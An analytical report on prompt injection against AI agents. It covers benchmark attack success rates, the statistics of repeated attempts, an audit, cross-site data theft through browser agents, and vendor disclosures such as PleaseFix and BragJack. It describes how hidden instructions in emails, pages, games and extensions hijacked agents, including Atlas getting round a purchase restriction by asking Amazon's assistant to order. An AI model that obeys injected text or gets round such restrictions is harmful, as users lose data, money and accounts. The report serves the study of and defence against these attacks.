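The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as the rates. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of the attacker, but was the most vulnerable of the four models against the newer one. A comparison of models based on one attacker may therefore not hold for another.

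Most of the responses in the Fable 5.1 tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a safety filter for cybersecurity blocks a request. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from one of those responses, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. In the earlier test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and there were no successes among the 369 from Fable 5.1.

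The rise from 9.26% to 56.87% therefore reflects the older model, Opus 4.8, more than Fable 5.1. Among Opus 4.8's responses, the success rate rose from 9.77% to roughly 88%. Fable 5.1's clean record is encouraging, but it covers only the requests that the filter let through. Those attacks may have been less dangerous than the ones the filter diverted, so the record doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted ones. The combined rate is still the relevant one for users, because the product includes the fallback.

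Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive. Gray Swan trained both attackers against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios it then used for the test, and a real target would have many chances to notice 200 attempts. The successes were also unevenly spread across scenarios. If the earlier attacker had the same 9.26% chance of success on every attempt, it would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts at each, but it never succeeded in nine of them.

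These coding figures don't apply to GUI agents, which were tested separately. Shade attacked models that were operating a graphical interface, again with 200 attempts per scenario and with training on the test cases. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%), each in a different one of the 14 scenarios. One of these successes came through the fallback model. Anthropic reports no GUI test with the longer-trained attacker.

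## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Known attacks now rarely succeed against the most resistant models, though they succeed more often when the agent operates a GUI than in other settings. In benchmark results from September 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 1.0% chance of making Claude Fable 5.1 take a harmful action. The chance was 4.1% when the agent operated a GUI, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, where agents call functions instead of using a screen. Most models from other developers had overall rates between 24% and 53%. These figures don't measure the chance that a particular user's agent will be hijacked, because every scenario in the benchmark contains an attack and most real screens do not.

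### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, which ran the public competition described earlier, built this benchmark from attacks that participants submitted. It removed duplicates and chose attacks that had worked on several models. The version used in September has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks try to make the agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment the user did not intend.

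Anthropic published results for three of its models in the system card for Fable 5.1. The table shows the estimated chance, in percent, that at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Fable 5.1's GUI rate of 4.1% comes from at most four successes. Gray Swan ran the model 7,124 times, about four times per attack, and five runs ended in a successful attack. At least one of the five was in coding, since the coding rate was above zero. One more success would have changed the GUI rate noticeably. The finding that the model was most vulnerable in GUI scenarios is more reliable than the exact rate, because participants in the public competition also succeeded more often in computer-use scenarios than in function-calling ones.

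The coding figure combines results from more than one model. The fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1 in roughly half of the coding runs, compared with fewer than 10% of the GUI and tool-use runs. The switch made no visible difference on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that an older model answered and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

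Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison, with 9.2% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an almost identical set of 1,810 attacks. The gap between Astra and Gemini is too small to rank them. OpenAI also tested with its safeguards on and gave no breakdown by surface, so the 8.5% doesn't show how well Astra itself resists attacks on a screen.

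Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but it reached other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections. It also did not test Qwen 3.8 on the GUI scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst. Both differences would favor Claude's competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

The benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, so it can't measure resistance to new ones. Gray Swan collected the attacks from competitions against other models, and nobody revised them for Fable 5.1. The results are also a few months old. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and found that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported, but cautioned that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude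 Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9.

### Separate tests on screens and in browsers

Besides the Shade GUI test described earlier, Anthropic runs a browser test with 110 environments and ten attempts in each. Professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer ones. The agent always encounters the attack, in a screenshot or the text of the page, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

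The table gives results for models using extended reasoning, without injection probes or other added protections against prompt injection.

| Model | GUI: successful attempts (%) | GUI: scenarios with a success | Browser: successful attempts (%) | Browser: environments with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 2 of 14 | 2.64 | 10 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 1 of 14 | 2.09 | 7 of 110 |
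| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4 of 14 | 0.28 | 2 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50 | 6 of 14 | 6.04 | 18 of 110 |

Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test and was close to worst in the GUI test, although both tests involve reading pages or screens that an attacker has altered. The GUI column is therefore of little use to a company choosing a model for browser work. As Anthropic says, the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in that column is noise, since it is only two successes against five in 2,800 attempts each.

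Of the 29 successful browser attacks counted against Fable 5.1, 20 were against Opus 4.8, an older model that took over in about 11% of attempts. Attackers succeeded in about one in six of the attempts where Opus 4.8 took over, compared with just under 1% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. Users of Anthropic's browser product get both models, but the product also always runs injection probes, so the rates in the table describe the models and not the product as sold.

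Switching off extended reasoning raised the attack success rate in the GUI test from 0.18% to 3.57% against Opus 5 and from 2.25% to 4.86% against Sonnet 5. A developer who turns reasoning off to make an agent faster or cheaper may also make it much easier to attack. The effect does not seem to be general, since reasoning lowered the success rate in some of Anthropic's coding tests and raised it in others.

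### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Real results can depart far from this formula, as they did for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attack on the model in a GUI succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With p at 0.178, the formula gives 79% after eight attempts. After 200, it gives a chance of about one in 10¹⁷ that every attempt has failed, yet about a fifth of the attacks had still not succeeded.

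The likeliest reason is that the scenarios differ. If scenario s has its own success probability pₛ and there are n scenarios, the average chance of a success within k attempts is

1 − (1/n) ∑ₛ (1 − pₛ)ᵏ.

For a given average pₛ, this is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario that the attacker has already beaten or in one where the attack cannot work.

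Anthropic's later GUI tests had 14 scenarios, and 11 successes out of 14 would give the 78.6% result. The attacker therefore probably never succeeded in the other three scenarios. The following table uses invented rates to show how the published figures could arise.

| Invented success rates per attempt | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 200 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% in all 14 scenarios | 17.8 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
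| 22.7% in 11 scenarios, 0% in three | 17.8 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| 75% in three scenarios, 3% in eight, 0% in three | 17.8 | 36.4 | 78.4 |

The last two rows both fit Anthropic's measurements at one attempt and at 200, but an attacker with ten attempts would succeed twice as often in one case as in the other. We can tell from the published measurements that the scenarios differed in difficulty, but not by how much. This matters a great deal when an attacker can choose the target. In the last row, an attacker who knew the three easy scenarios would usually need only one or two attempts.

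Another possible reason for the shortfall is that attempts on the same scenario resemble each other, so whatever defeats the first also defeats the next fifty. In that case, an attacker with different ideas might break the three scenarios that this one did not.

The simple formula, which treats attempts as independent, can work reasonably well over a small number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 in an earlier Gray Swan test. From the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close. It predicts 99% for 100, which is far too high, presumably because the attacker had already succeeded in the easy scenarios by then.

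In Anthropic's September tests, successful attacks also clustered in particular environments. In the browser test, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. If every environment had been equally vulnerable, about 26 would have had at least one success, but only 10 did. In the GUI test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 were in a single scenario.

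An attacker who doesn't care which user's agent is hijacked can attack many agents once each. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of hijacked agents is then the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of agents that read the email. If the scenarios were equally vulnerable, Fable 5.1's 4.1% GUI rate within 15 attempts would correspond to roughly 0.3% per attempt, or an average of about three hijacked agents per thousand. Any one email could hijack none or many, because all the agents would read the same text.

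### An audit with no successes

A June 2026 audit by Saban found no vulnerability in its main test. Saban built eight websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum and a staff portal, and wrote 24 tasks that took 4 to 12 actions each. The agents received a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Saban wrote 56 attack texts by hand, some based on descriptions in earlier papers, and placed them in pop-ups, visible text, hidden text, help text or altered page code.

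Most of the audit's 793 runs provide little evidence about current models, because 635 of them used the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Of those 635 runs, 564 were single-step tests, in which attacks succeeded 6% to 7% of the time, mostly by telling the agent that its task was already complete. These successes at least confirm that the detector could register one. The other 158 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer but have also been surpassed.

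Two of those 158 runs initially counted as successful attacks. Both involved checking a bank balance, and the correct balance had changed during the experiment. Saban excluded the affected task, which left no successes in 140 runs. The exclusion was reasonable and makes little difference, since two successes in 158 runs is only 1.3%.

Zero successes don't prove a rate of zero. Saban's 95% upper bound, u, is the rate at which 140 failures in a row would occur only 2.5% of the time:

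(1 − u)¹⁴⁰ = 0.025, so u = 2.6%.

This treats the runs as independent, but many reused the same tasks and similar texts, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Some runs were also uninformative. In the final set of 40, which imitated the most successful attacks in the literature, GPT-5.4 could complete the task in only half of its 20 cases even when there was no attack.

Saban also tested four versions of the agent's standing instructions. One told it to follow any instructions or notices it saw on a page, which should have made it easy to hijack. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted in all 24 runs across the four versions, and Saban concludes that its resistance comes from training, not from a cautious prompt. That is plausible, but by the same calculation, 24 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

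### How the audit fits with adaptive attacks

The audit found a 0% success rate, but SIR, an adaptive search, succeeded against the related Claude Opus 4.6 in 54% of cases. Saban's explanation is that the exact wording matters more than the general technique. Attacks written by hand tend to resemble those that developers have trained their models to reject, whereas an automated search can find wording the models have not learned to recognise.

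To test this, Saban ran a small automated attacker based on a random search from an earlier project, AutoInject. It added a string of 5 to 30 randomly chosen word fragments to a hand-written attack and tried the result on the agent. After a failure, it replaced half of the fragments and tried again, up to five times. All 100 runs, across two tasks, five starting texts and two models, failed. They cost about $10 in total.

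The experiment provides very little evidence about automated attacks in general. The search scored each attempt as a success or a failure and stopped at the first success, so the scores gave no information about which failed attempts had come close. In effect, it made five random guesses per case. SIR, by contrast, identified what had stopped the attack after each failure. Saban describes the result in one place as an upper bound on what such an attacker can do within its budget, but elsewhere concedes that it is a lower bound for attackers of this type and sets no limit on stronger ones.

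Chance alone could explain some of the gap in success rates between one attempt and many. A success rate of 2.6% per attempt is compatible with the audit, and at that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 23% of the time. SIR's 54% is well above this, so its revisions probably contributed more than the extra attempts did, although it was measured on a different model and different tasks. The audit comes closest to representing an attacker who reads about a technique, writes one version and posts it, while the adaptive tests better represent someone who subscribes to the agent and practises on it.

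Saban's small retest of VPI-Bench on newer models complicates this explanation. The agent attempted the attacker's task in only 1 of the 30 pop-up runs mentioned earlier, but in 5 of 20 runs where the malicious text was part of the page's content. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and the retest didn't search for wording that worked better on the newer models, so an attack evidently doesn't need optimised wording to make an agent attempt the attacker's task.

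In most of the five attempts, the agent opened a page where it would have handed over data, but a login screen in the test environment stopped it. Saban's main test might not have counted such a run as a success. With so few runs, the true rate for text in the page could be between about 9% and 49%. Still, the result agrees with the original study's finding that malicious instructions are more dangerous when they fit the user's task.

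### Why the rates can't simply be compared

The same model can have very different attack success rates on successive versions of one benchmark. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to the model's system card, and that Fable 5 had a rate of 2.8%. In the September card, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's 4.8% on the same version of the benchmark, but only half the older 2.0% figure.

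Gray Swan's benchmark had changed in the meantime. Attacks from the competitions often work better on the models that participants were targeting, which makes those models look worse than others. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting some older models that had been targets, which let it use nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks from the data. It also tested with its safety filters on for the first time, which sent some requests to an older model. The new scenarios and attacks are the more likely cause of the higher rates, because attacks succeeded slightly more often when Fable 5 answered directly (1.43% of runs) than when an older model answered for it (1.13%).

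Together, those two percentages imply an attack success rate of about 1.25% per run for Fable 5, twice the 0.6% that Anthropic's results chart shows for a single attempt. Both are valid averages of the same experiment, but the chart probably weights every scenario equally, while the 1.25% figure weights every run equally and so counts scenarios with many attacks more heavily.

OpenAI's models have improved much more on the company's own tests than on an outside benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI later reported 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%, and converting both figures to rates per attempt barely changes the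 ratio. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them internally, so the smaller improvement, measured with outside attacks, is probably the better guide.

OpenAI also built one scenario in which a browsing agent comes across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, which largely explains why Sol's rate was so much higher than its 3.77% average. A vulnerable model's rate depends heavily on the scenario, so a figure means little without knowing how the researchers chose the scenario.

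Definitions of success vary just as much. WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for web agents (Evtimov et al., 2025), is often cited for an attack success rate of 58.3%. That figure counts runs in which the agent began to follow the injected instructions, many of which may end without harm. The public competition usually required the action to be completed and concealed, so the same agent behaviour could produce a high rate in WASP and a low rate in the competition.

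Whether an agent is coding or using a browser doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable it is. In Gray Swan's benchmark, coding was much safer than GUI work for Fable 5.1, but Saban found the reverse for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both models resisted every hand-written attack in the browser. When the attacker's instructions were in skill files, which are documents that tell a coding agent how to carry out a kind of task, the most effective method against each model succeeded in 40 of 40 attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The averages over all methods were 33.3% and 66.8%, respectively.

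Saban takes this as evidence that developers have concentrated on protecting browsers, the most heavily attacked surface. Where the text appears may matter just as much, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but has no such reason to follow a stranger's review. A GUI agent that loads instructions from such a file could have the same weakness, even if it scores well on web pages.

Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic system cards had used reasoning, because a default had changed. Reasoning made a twentyfold difference for Opus 5 on screens, so a mistake like this can matter more than the difference between two generations of models.

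The safest comparisons are between models that faced the same attacks in one experiment, with the same settings and number of attempts. Comparisons over time are harder because the old experiments often can't be repeated. Saban found that in four of six prominent papers on attacks against computer-use agents, the main target was no longer available and the researchers had not released their optimised attack texts. Saban had planned to rerun the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target in two of the papers, but Anthropic withdrew the Claude 3 family first. As a result, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from the high success rates of 2024 and 2025 to Saban's 0% comes from better models and how much from weaker copies of the original attacks.

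## Have products in use been hijacked?

Researchers have hijacked several products in use, including browser agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity. In August 2025, researchers at Brave reported an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, which competes with Brave's own (*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*). Four disclosures in 2026 each reported tests of at least five products.

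The four disclosures demonstrate that an attack can work on a real product under conditions the researcher arranged. They don't show how common injected text is on public websites or how many users it has harmed. Finding such text on a public website would show that someone is trying to hijack agents, but not that any agent followed it. To confirm harm, an investigator has to find a user who lost money, data or an account because of what an agent did.

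### How an agent carries data between websites

Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, domain name and port number, so different websites have different origins. A script from one origin normally can't read or change a page from another, even if one page is embedded in the other. This lets people open an unfamiliar site while logged in to their bank in another tab.

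An agent can undo this protection because it reads pages from several origins and acts with the user's authority. Suppose the shop's checkout page shows a banner, which is really a small page from the advertiser's site. The same-origin policy stops the banner from reading the delivery address next to it, but an agent could carry the address across:

1. The banner contains text telling AI agents to copy any summary of the page into the banner's own form.
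2. The user asks the agent to summarise the order.
3. The agent reads the shop's page and the banner together, and follows the banner's instruction.
4. It types the summary, including the address, into the form, which sends it to the advertiser.

The browser doesn't block this, since the user could have typed the same text. Only the agent's resistance to prompt injection then protects one site from the other.

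### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February. They built a web page saying that a fictional Alice liked cats, and embedded in it a page from another origin saying that she also liked horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about the outer page, it must have read the embedded one. They counted a capability as present if an agent showed it even once, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times.

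The table lists Atlas, OpenAI's browser, twice because it had a separate Agent Mode for carrying out tasks.

| Agent | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads a password hidden behind dots | Types into a page when the user asks | Typed what the page told it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
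| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four products could both read content embedded from another site and type into a page: Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude in Chrome, Chrome with Gemini, and Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft only on Atlas, where the outer page could steal from the embedded page and the embedded page could steal from the outer one. An embedded advertisement that steals from the page around it is the greater worry, because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them but may well show third-party advertisements.

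The other three products refused a simple instruction on a page, even though the researchers had asked them to do whatever the page specified. The study therefore shows that these products lacked a barrier between sites, but it doesn't show that a stranger could have exploited this. A stronger test would search for wording that the agents obey. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) does this by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the injected text.

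Claude in Chrome could also run its own scripts inside any page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider the most dangerous capability. In one test, it followed instructions in an embedded page from another site and altered the outer page, after asking for and receiving the user's approval.

Agents that remember earlier browsing can also mix up information from different sites, even without an injected instruction. Late in the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had gathered from earlier pages and chats. In the same way, a fake bank site could leave a false telephone number in an agent's memory, and the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's, though the experiments didn't test this example.

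The safer products were safer largely because they could do less. Edge's agent was the only one in the study that read tabs from different sites without asking permission, but it couldn't type into pages. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button.

The researchers reported their findings to all seven vendors but mention no fixes. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but it declined the report, according to a later announcement by the University of Washington. Microsoft partly funded the study through gifts, and its browser was among the safer ones. But the researchers published their test pages and prompts, so others can check the results.

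Atlas, the only browser on which the theft succeeded, is no longer available. OpenAI scheduled it to stop working on August 9, 2026, and pointed users to the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. The study did not cover either.

### Three disclosures by security companies

The other disclosures come from companies with a financial interest in the findings. LayerX sells browser security software, and Zenity (2026) sells protection for AI agents. The vendors paid Forever Security about $20,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

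| | BioShocking | PleaseFix | BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by | LayerX, June | Zenity, March and August | Forever Security, September |
| Mechanism | A fake game teaches the agent that normal rules don't apply | The agent takes instructions in ordinary content as part of the user's request | An extension sends commands through a page the agent trusts |
| What the attacker needs | A web page, and a user who asks the agent to play | A way to send an email or invitation, or post a comment | An extension installed in the user's browser |
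| Products | Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Edge | Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Edge, Opera Neon |
| Vendor response | One fix, one failed fix, one report closed, three vendors silent | Some fixes; others called the behaviour intended | Fixes from Google and Microsoft; bounties for all five products |

### BioShocking

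LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After an agent had learned to give these answers, the game's next step was to open another page and copy the text there. That page redirected to a private code repository where the user was logged in, and the text was login details. All six agents LayerX tested copied the details and passed them on to finish the game.

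The login details were a harmless test file, and the user had to visit the page and ask the agent to play. LayerX argues that injected text or a poisoned memory could create the same false context without a game, but it demonstrated only the game. It gives no success rates. It also reports no attempt to obtain the file without the puzzle, so it's unclear whether the agents copied the text because of the false context or would have followed the same instruction on any page.

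LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) repeats this account and says the magazine contacted the vendors, but includes no replies from them.

### PleaseFix

Zenity's attacks are indirect prompt injections that start with content the user has good reason to show the agent, and they require much less of the user than BioShocking does. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which the researchers sent an email with hidden instructions and the user asked Claude to summarise recent messages. Claude ran code that copied the inbox to the researchers' server, then gave the user the summary. With access to the inbox, the researchers could also intercept login codes and take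 over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts.

According to Zenity, the code ran without approval even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. The researchers also shared all the user's Google Drive files with an outside account, but in that mode the user first had to approve a plan that included Google Drive. Many users might have approved the plan because it looked reasonable. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that the victim "never clicks anything", but sharing the files in this mode did require a click.

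The other demonstrations show how much an agent's reach matters:

- **Atlas:** SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how a comment on X led the agent to send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. A restriction stopped it from pressing the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's own AI assistant to place the order.
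- **Comet:** A calendar invitation led the agent to read files on the user's computer and take over the user's account with 1Password, a password manager.
- **Gemini in Chrome and Edge:** Both agents reached programs running on the user's own computer, a zone that developers tend to treat as trusted. Gemini deleted servers in a cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database.

In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests a few months earlier, Edge's agent couldn't type into a web page. A product that is safe because it can do little may become less safe when its maker adds features.

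The vendors disagreed with Zenity about whether they had anything to fix. Anthropic received the first report in December 2025 and closed it a month later as "informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix. It ruled a second report ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity says the attack still worked when it published the details. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report in January but had not patched Atlas by August, a few days before the browser was shut down. Perplexity blocked its agent's access to local files. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* that this ended the original attack, while Notebookcheck reports that Zenity bypassed the fix twice.

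Zenity's March announcement called PleaseFix a family of critical vulnerabilities, but its chief technology officer, Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, calls the underlying problems "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury's description is closer to the vendors' position and helps explain why some of them declined to issue a patch. An agent that could no longer read email and act on other sites would be much less useful.

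Zenity Labs does not report how often its attacks on Claude succeeded. A researcher can revise an email until it works and then show only that version, so the demonstrations are compatible with the low attack success rates measured in laboratory tests of recent models.

### BragJack

BragJack uses a browser extension to send commands to AI assistants. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), each of these assistants has one part in the browser, which reads the screen and carries out actions, and another on the company's servers, which chooses the actions. The browser part accepts commands only from one page on the vendor's site. An extension can't send it commands directly, but can alter that page and send them from there. Training a model to ignore instructions in web content wouldn't prevent this, because the commands come through a channel the assistant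 is designed to trust.

The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic. With these, Forever Security took control of the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome, it could instead read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. In Comet, it could also read local files and the browsing history.

An attacker whose extension can change any page can often already read what the user types there and submit forms. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes extensions for Chrome and Edge that stole saved login details without an AI agent. BragJack therefore gives the attacker less new power in Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome than in Chrome and Comet, where the attacker can also read files on the user's computer. The official severity scores fit this pattern,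 at 8.8 out of 10 for the flaw in Chrome and 4.2 for the one in Edge.

Google fixed Chrome in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed Edge in July, both before the September disclosure. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that the vendors accepted its reports, but don't show that the vendors fixed the flaw.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in Anthropic's products. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic closed two reports of such a flaw as resolved, but the security company Manifold found that a bypass still worked eight releases later. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) described an extension that could approve Claude's permission prompts and run code on the user's computer.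 Running code there gives an attacker more than control of web pages, which an extension can often change anyway.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of these demonstrations is evidence that criminals have hijacked anyone's agent. The Hacker News states that BragJack was not seen in the wild, and LayerX describes its own demonstration as a controlled test. Cubbins reports real password thefts, but the extensions involved did not use an agent.

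Incident databases can make researchers' tests look like confirmed harm. For example, OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, says that the PleaseFix flaws caused "significant harm" to users, citing spam sent to WhatsApp contacts. But it also calls the attack a proof of concept.

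A lack of reported victims would also be weak evidence that agents are safe. In Zenity's attack on Claude, the user received the summary they had asked for and had no obvious reason to suspect anything. When phishing messages come from someone's own WhatsApp account, it looks as if a person stole the password. Criminals may have had little reason to attack agents so far, since malicious extensions and ordinary phishing already work on people who don't use agents.

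Injected text on a public website is easier to find than a victim but harder to interpret, because a comment that a researcher planted for a test can look exactly like one planted by a criminal. To connect the text to a loss, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read and did next, and the user may not have one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude in Chrome, unlike the other agents they tested, did not save its conversations to the user's account.

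## How far do training and screening protect the model?

Developers can train a model to resist attacks and can screen what it reads and does. In Anthropic's tests, these measures stopped nearly all known attacks on browser agents but helped much less when the agent operated a GUI directly. They also tend to fail against an attacker who can test attacks on them first. The table shows where each defence acts in the agent loop and what it misses.

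| Defence | Where it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | In the model's weights, and so in every decision | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Warning in the prompt | In the instructions the model reads along with the screen | Requests that look like a normal part of the task |
| Hardened visual encoder | Where the model turns pixels into numbers | Readable text, fake dialogs and false labels |
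| Injection probe | Between the observation and the decision | Manipulation without instructions, such as a sponsored slot |
| Action classifier | Between the decision and the click | Harmful actions that resemble the right one, such as paying 51 instead of 50 |

All five work with what the agent has already seen or decided, so none of them notices a button that moves after the screenshot.

### Training on attacks

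In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. In the notation used earlier, and with θ for the model's weights, the aim is to find the θ that

minimises the average over tasks q of max Pr_θ(G | q, δ), with the maximum taken over all changes δ in Δ.

The maximum represents the attacker's best change to each task, and developers train the model to make even that change unlikely to work. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly, so developers must also reward it for finishing the user's task. Nobody can compute the true maximum, because Δ includes every text a stranger might write. Developers instead use the best attacks they can find, so the model may remain vulnerable to others.

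Anthropic used a version of this method for Claude Opus 4.5, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model when it recognised them and refused to comply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle in which the attacks improve too:

1. A language model, the attacker, drafts an injection.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns its actions and its full reasoning.
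3. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, several times, before submitting a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that beat the current one, and the cycle starts again.

In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. It had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show users.

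OpenAI released the retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025 but published no attack success rates for the old or new version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The new version did not stop the attacks that Zenity later disclosed. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

Academic researchers have trained agents against attackers in similar ways. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with web agents that receive both a screenshot and an accessibility tree. The browser builds both from the DOM, so an attacker who changes the DOM can alter both at once, leaving the agent no accurate version to compare with the false one. Protecting only one input could also make the agent easier to attack through the other. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey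 about robots and other physical systems, describes a case where adversarial training on one input channel had this effect on a model.

Liu, Li and colleagues therefore train the agent on both inputs together, in three stages. They report that this substantially reduces the risk from attacks and makes the agent more efficient on tasks outside the training distribution. Those tasks came from MiniWoB++, a set of small, simplified web pages, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a crowded online shop or inbox.

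Another weakness of such training is that a fixed task teaches the agent nothing more once it can solve it. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) addresses this by training three models together. One writes new tasks, the second plants one injection per run, and the third is the agent. They train in a simulated web, where a fourth model predicts what each page will look like after each action. The agent's task completion under attacks from Kimi K3, which took no part in the training, rose from 23.00% to 30.72%. The agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks, and the completion rate alone doesn't show whether the attacks or the agent's limited ability caused those failures.

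### Warnings in the prompt

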